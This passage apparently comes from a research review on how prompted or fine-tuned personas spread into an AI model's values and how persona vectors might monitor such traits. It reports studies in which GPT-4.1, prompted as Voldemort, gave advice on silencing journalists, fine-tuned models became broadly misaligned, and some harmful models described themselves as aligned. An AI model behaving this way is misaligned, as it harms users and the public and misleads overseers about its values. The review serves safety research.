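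GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort whether the character came from sample answers, a system prompt or fine-tuning. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused after the sample answers but gave advice under the system prompt. A two-sentence prompt led to the character being adopted at least as deeply as fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning caused more drift on some measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the character, scoring 0.35 for depth under the system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B.

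Adopting a persona deeply didn't always lead to harm. Models played Marie Curie convincingly with almost no value drift. GPT-4o adopted a mystical character called Spiral to a depth of 0.81 and still refused all 40 harmful requests. This fits character inference, which predicts that side effects depend on which character the model adopts.

Berczi and colleagues found no case where a model's values drifted far unless it had deeply adopted the persona. That may not hold for tone instructions, because their depth score relies heavily on whether the model claims the character's identity. "Be blunt" gives the model no identity to claim, so a blunt model could score low on depth and still behave badly. The scores also depend on how the test questions are worded. The Voldemort persona justified its modern knowledge in character 94% of the time after a leading question and 55% after an open one.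 Most combinations of model and persona had only eight samples per question.

### How far training results explain prompts

Most of the evidence that traits come in bundles is from fine-tuning, while most evidence about prompts concerns traits that the prompt asked for:

| Finding | How the researchers changed the model |
|---|---|
| A persona vector activates before the reply begins | System prompts |
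| Narrow bad advice leads to broad misalignment | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Features for toxic and sarcastic characters become more active | Fine-tuning |
| Those features can cause misalignment | Steering |
| Some harmful models describe themselves as aligned | Fine-tuning |
| A character's false beliefs barely change what the model represents as true | System prompts, sample answers and light fine-tuning |
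| Models adopt a character deeply, with or without value drift | Mostly system prompts and sample answers |

There are good reasons to think that prompting and fine-tuning work partly through the same internal mechanisms. Marks and colleagues emphasise that prompts and training data can both raise or lower the same persona vectors. The toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues found through fine-tuning, also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both training triggers and matching prompts can activate a character learned in fine-tuning, though it calls its persona-vector evidence correlational. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction linked to a model's default assistant character and finds that both deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can move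 the model away from it.

Li and colleagues argue that prompts and fine-tuning are fundamentally different. They compared models trained on insecure code with the same models under an "evil" system prompt or after eight sample evil replies. The table shows how strongly a test prompt's distance from the insecure-code data was related to how evil the reply was. A negative number means that replies to more distant prompts were less evil.

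| | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| "Evil" system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Evil sample replies | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

With the system prompt, the correlation is strongly negative in Olmo, matching the one for fine-tuning, and strongly positive in Gemma. The team emphasises the average, which is close to zero (−0.08) and obscures this difference. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because an instruction to be evil applies to every reply, while insecure code is a narrow cue. A prompt that asks only for insecure code, or only for bluntness, would be a fairer match.

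Fine-tuning results are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about prompts. They make it plausible that an instruction to offend could bring out a hostile character, as may have happened with Grok. But they can't show how large the effect would be, or rule out simpler causes, such as the model copying a hostile thread. In Graham's experiments, the spread to other subjects was much smaller with a few examples in a prompt than with training.

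### Reading spillover from a persona vector

A persona vector could avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. It doesn't require the model to describe itself, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't directly distort the reading. A developer could also take readings for dozens of traits before the model writes a reply.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) present a tool for people designing chatbots that measures eight traits from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the last token of the system prompt. To test it, they had another model write prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the measurements for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination.

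Those figures compare the readings with what the prompts asked for, not with what the chatbot did. They also don't show whether a prompt for one trait changes the readings for others. The readings depend on more than a prompt's meaning, because shorter prompts gave more extreme scores and incomplete sentences gave unstable ones. A developer would therefore need control prompts of the same length and style as the persona instruction.

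Overlap between vectors is a further problem. If a prompt moves the activations a distance *d* along the vector for trait A, the reading for trait B changes by:

change in reading for B = *d* × cosine similarity of A and B

Suppose the vectors for impoliteness and evil have a similarity of 0.5. A prompt that moves the model 2 units along the impoliteness vector then raises the evil reading by 1 unit, even if it changes nothing else. This increase could be real spillover, if the model's later layers respond to the shift by producing crueller replies, or it could be a side effect of how the researchers built the two vectors. Researchers can only tell which by checking whether the replies became crueller.

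What a vector is made from also matters. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for describing oneself as misaligned were almost at right angles. A vector built from self-descriptions, like the ones Blas's team used for steering, might therefore miss a change in behaviour. Checking vectors against a questionnaire has a similar weakness. *PERSONA* used a 44-item Big Five test, so its results don't show that the vectors measure behaviour any better than the test does.

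Some traits are also hard to extract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits in two open models. Extraction worked for sarcasm and impoliteness in both, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil replies needed to build an evil vector, so the team took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. The traits a developer most wants to monitor may therefore be the hardest to measure in a well-trained model.

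A persona vector is probably more useful than a questionnaire for deciding which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) sensibly combines the vector reading with another model's rating of the reply and the choice the model makes, such as how much money it shares. For a blunt persona, the equivalent choice might be whether the model corrects a user's mistake without insulting them. Outsiders can't take vector readings from a model like Grok while its activations are private, so they have only its replies as evidence.
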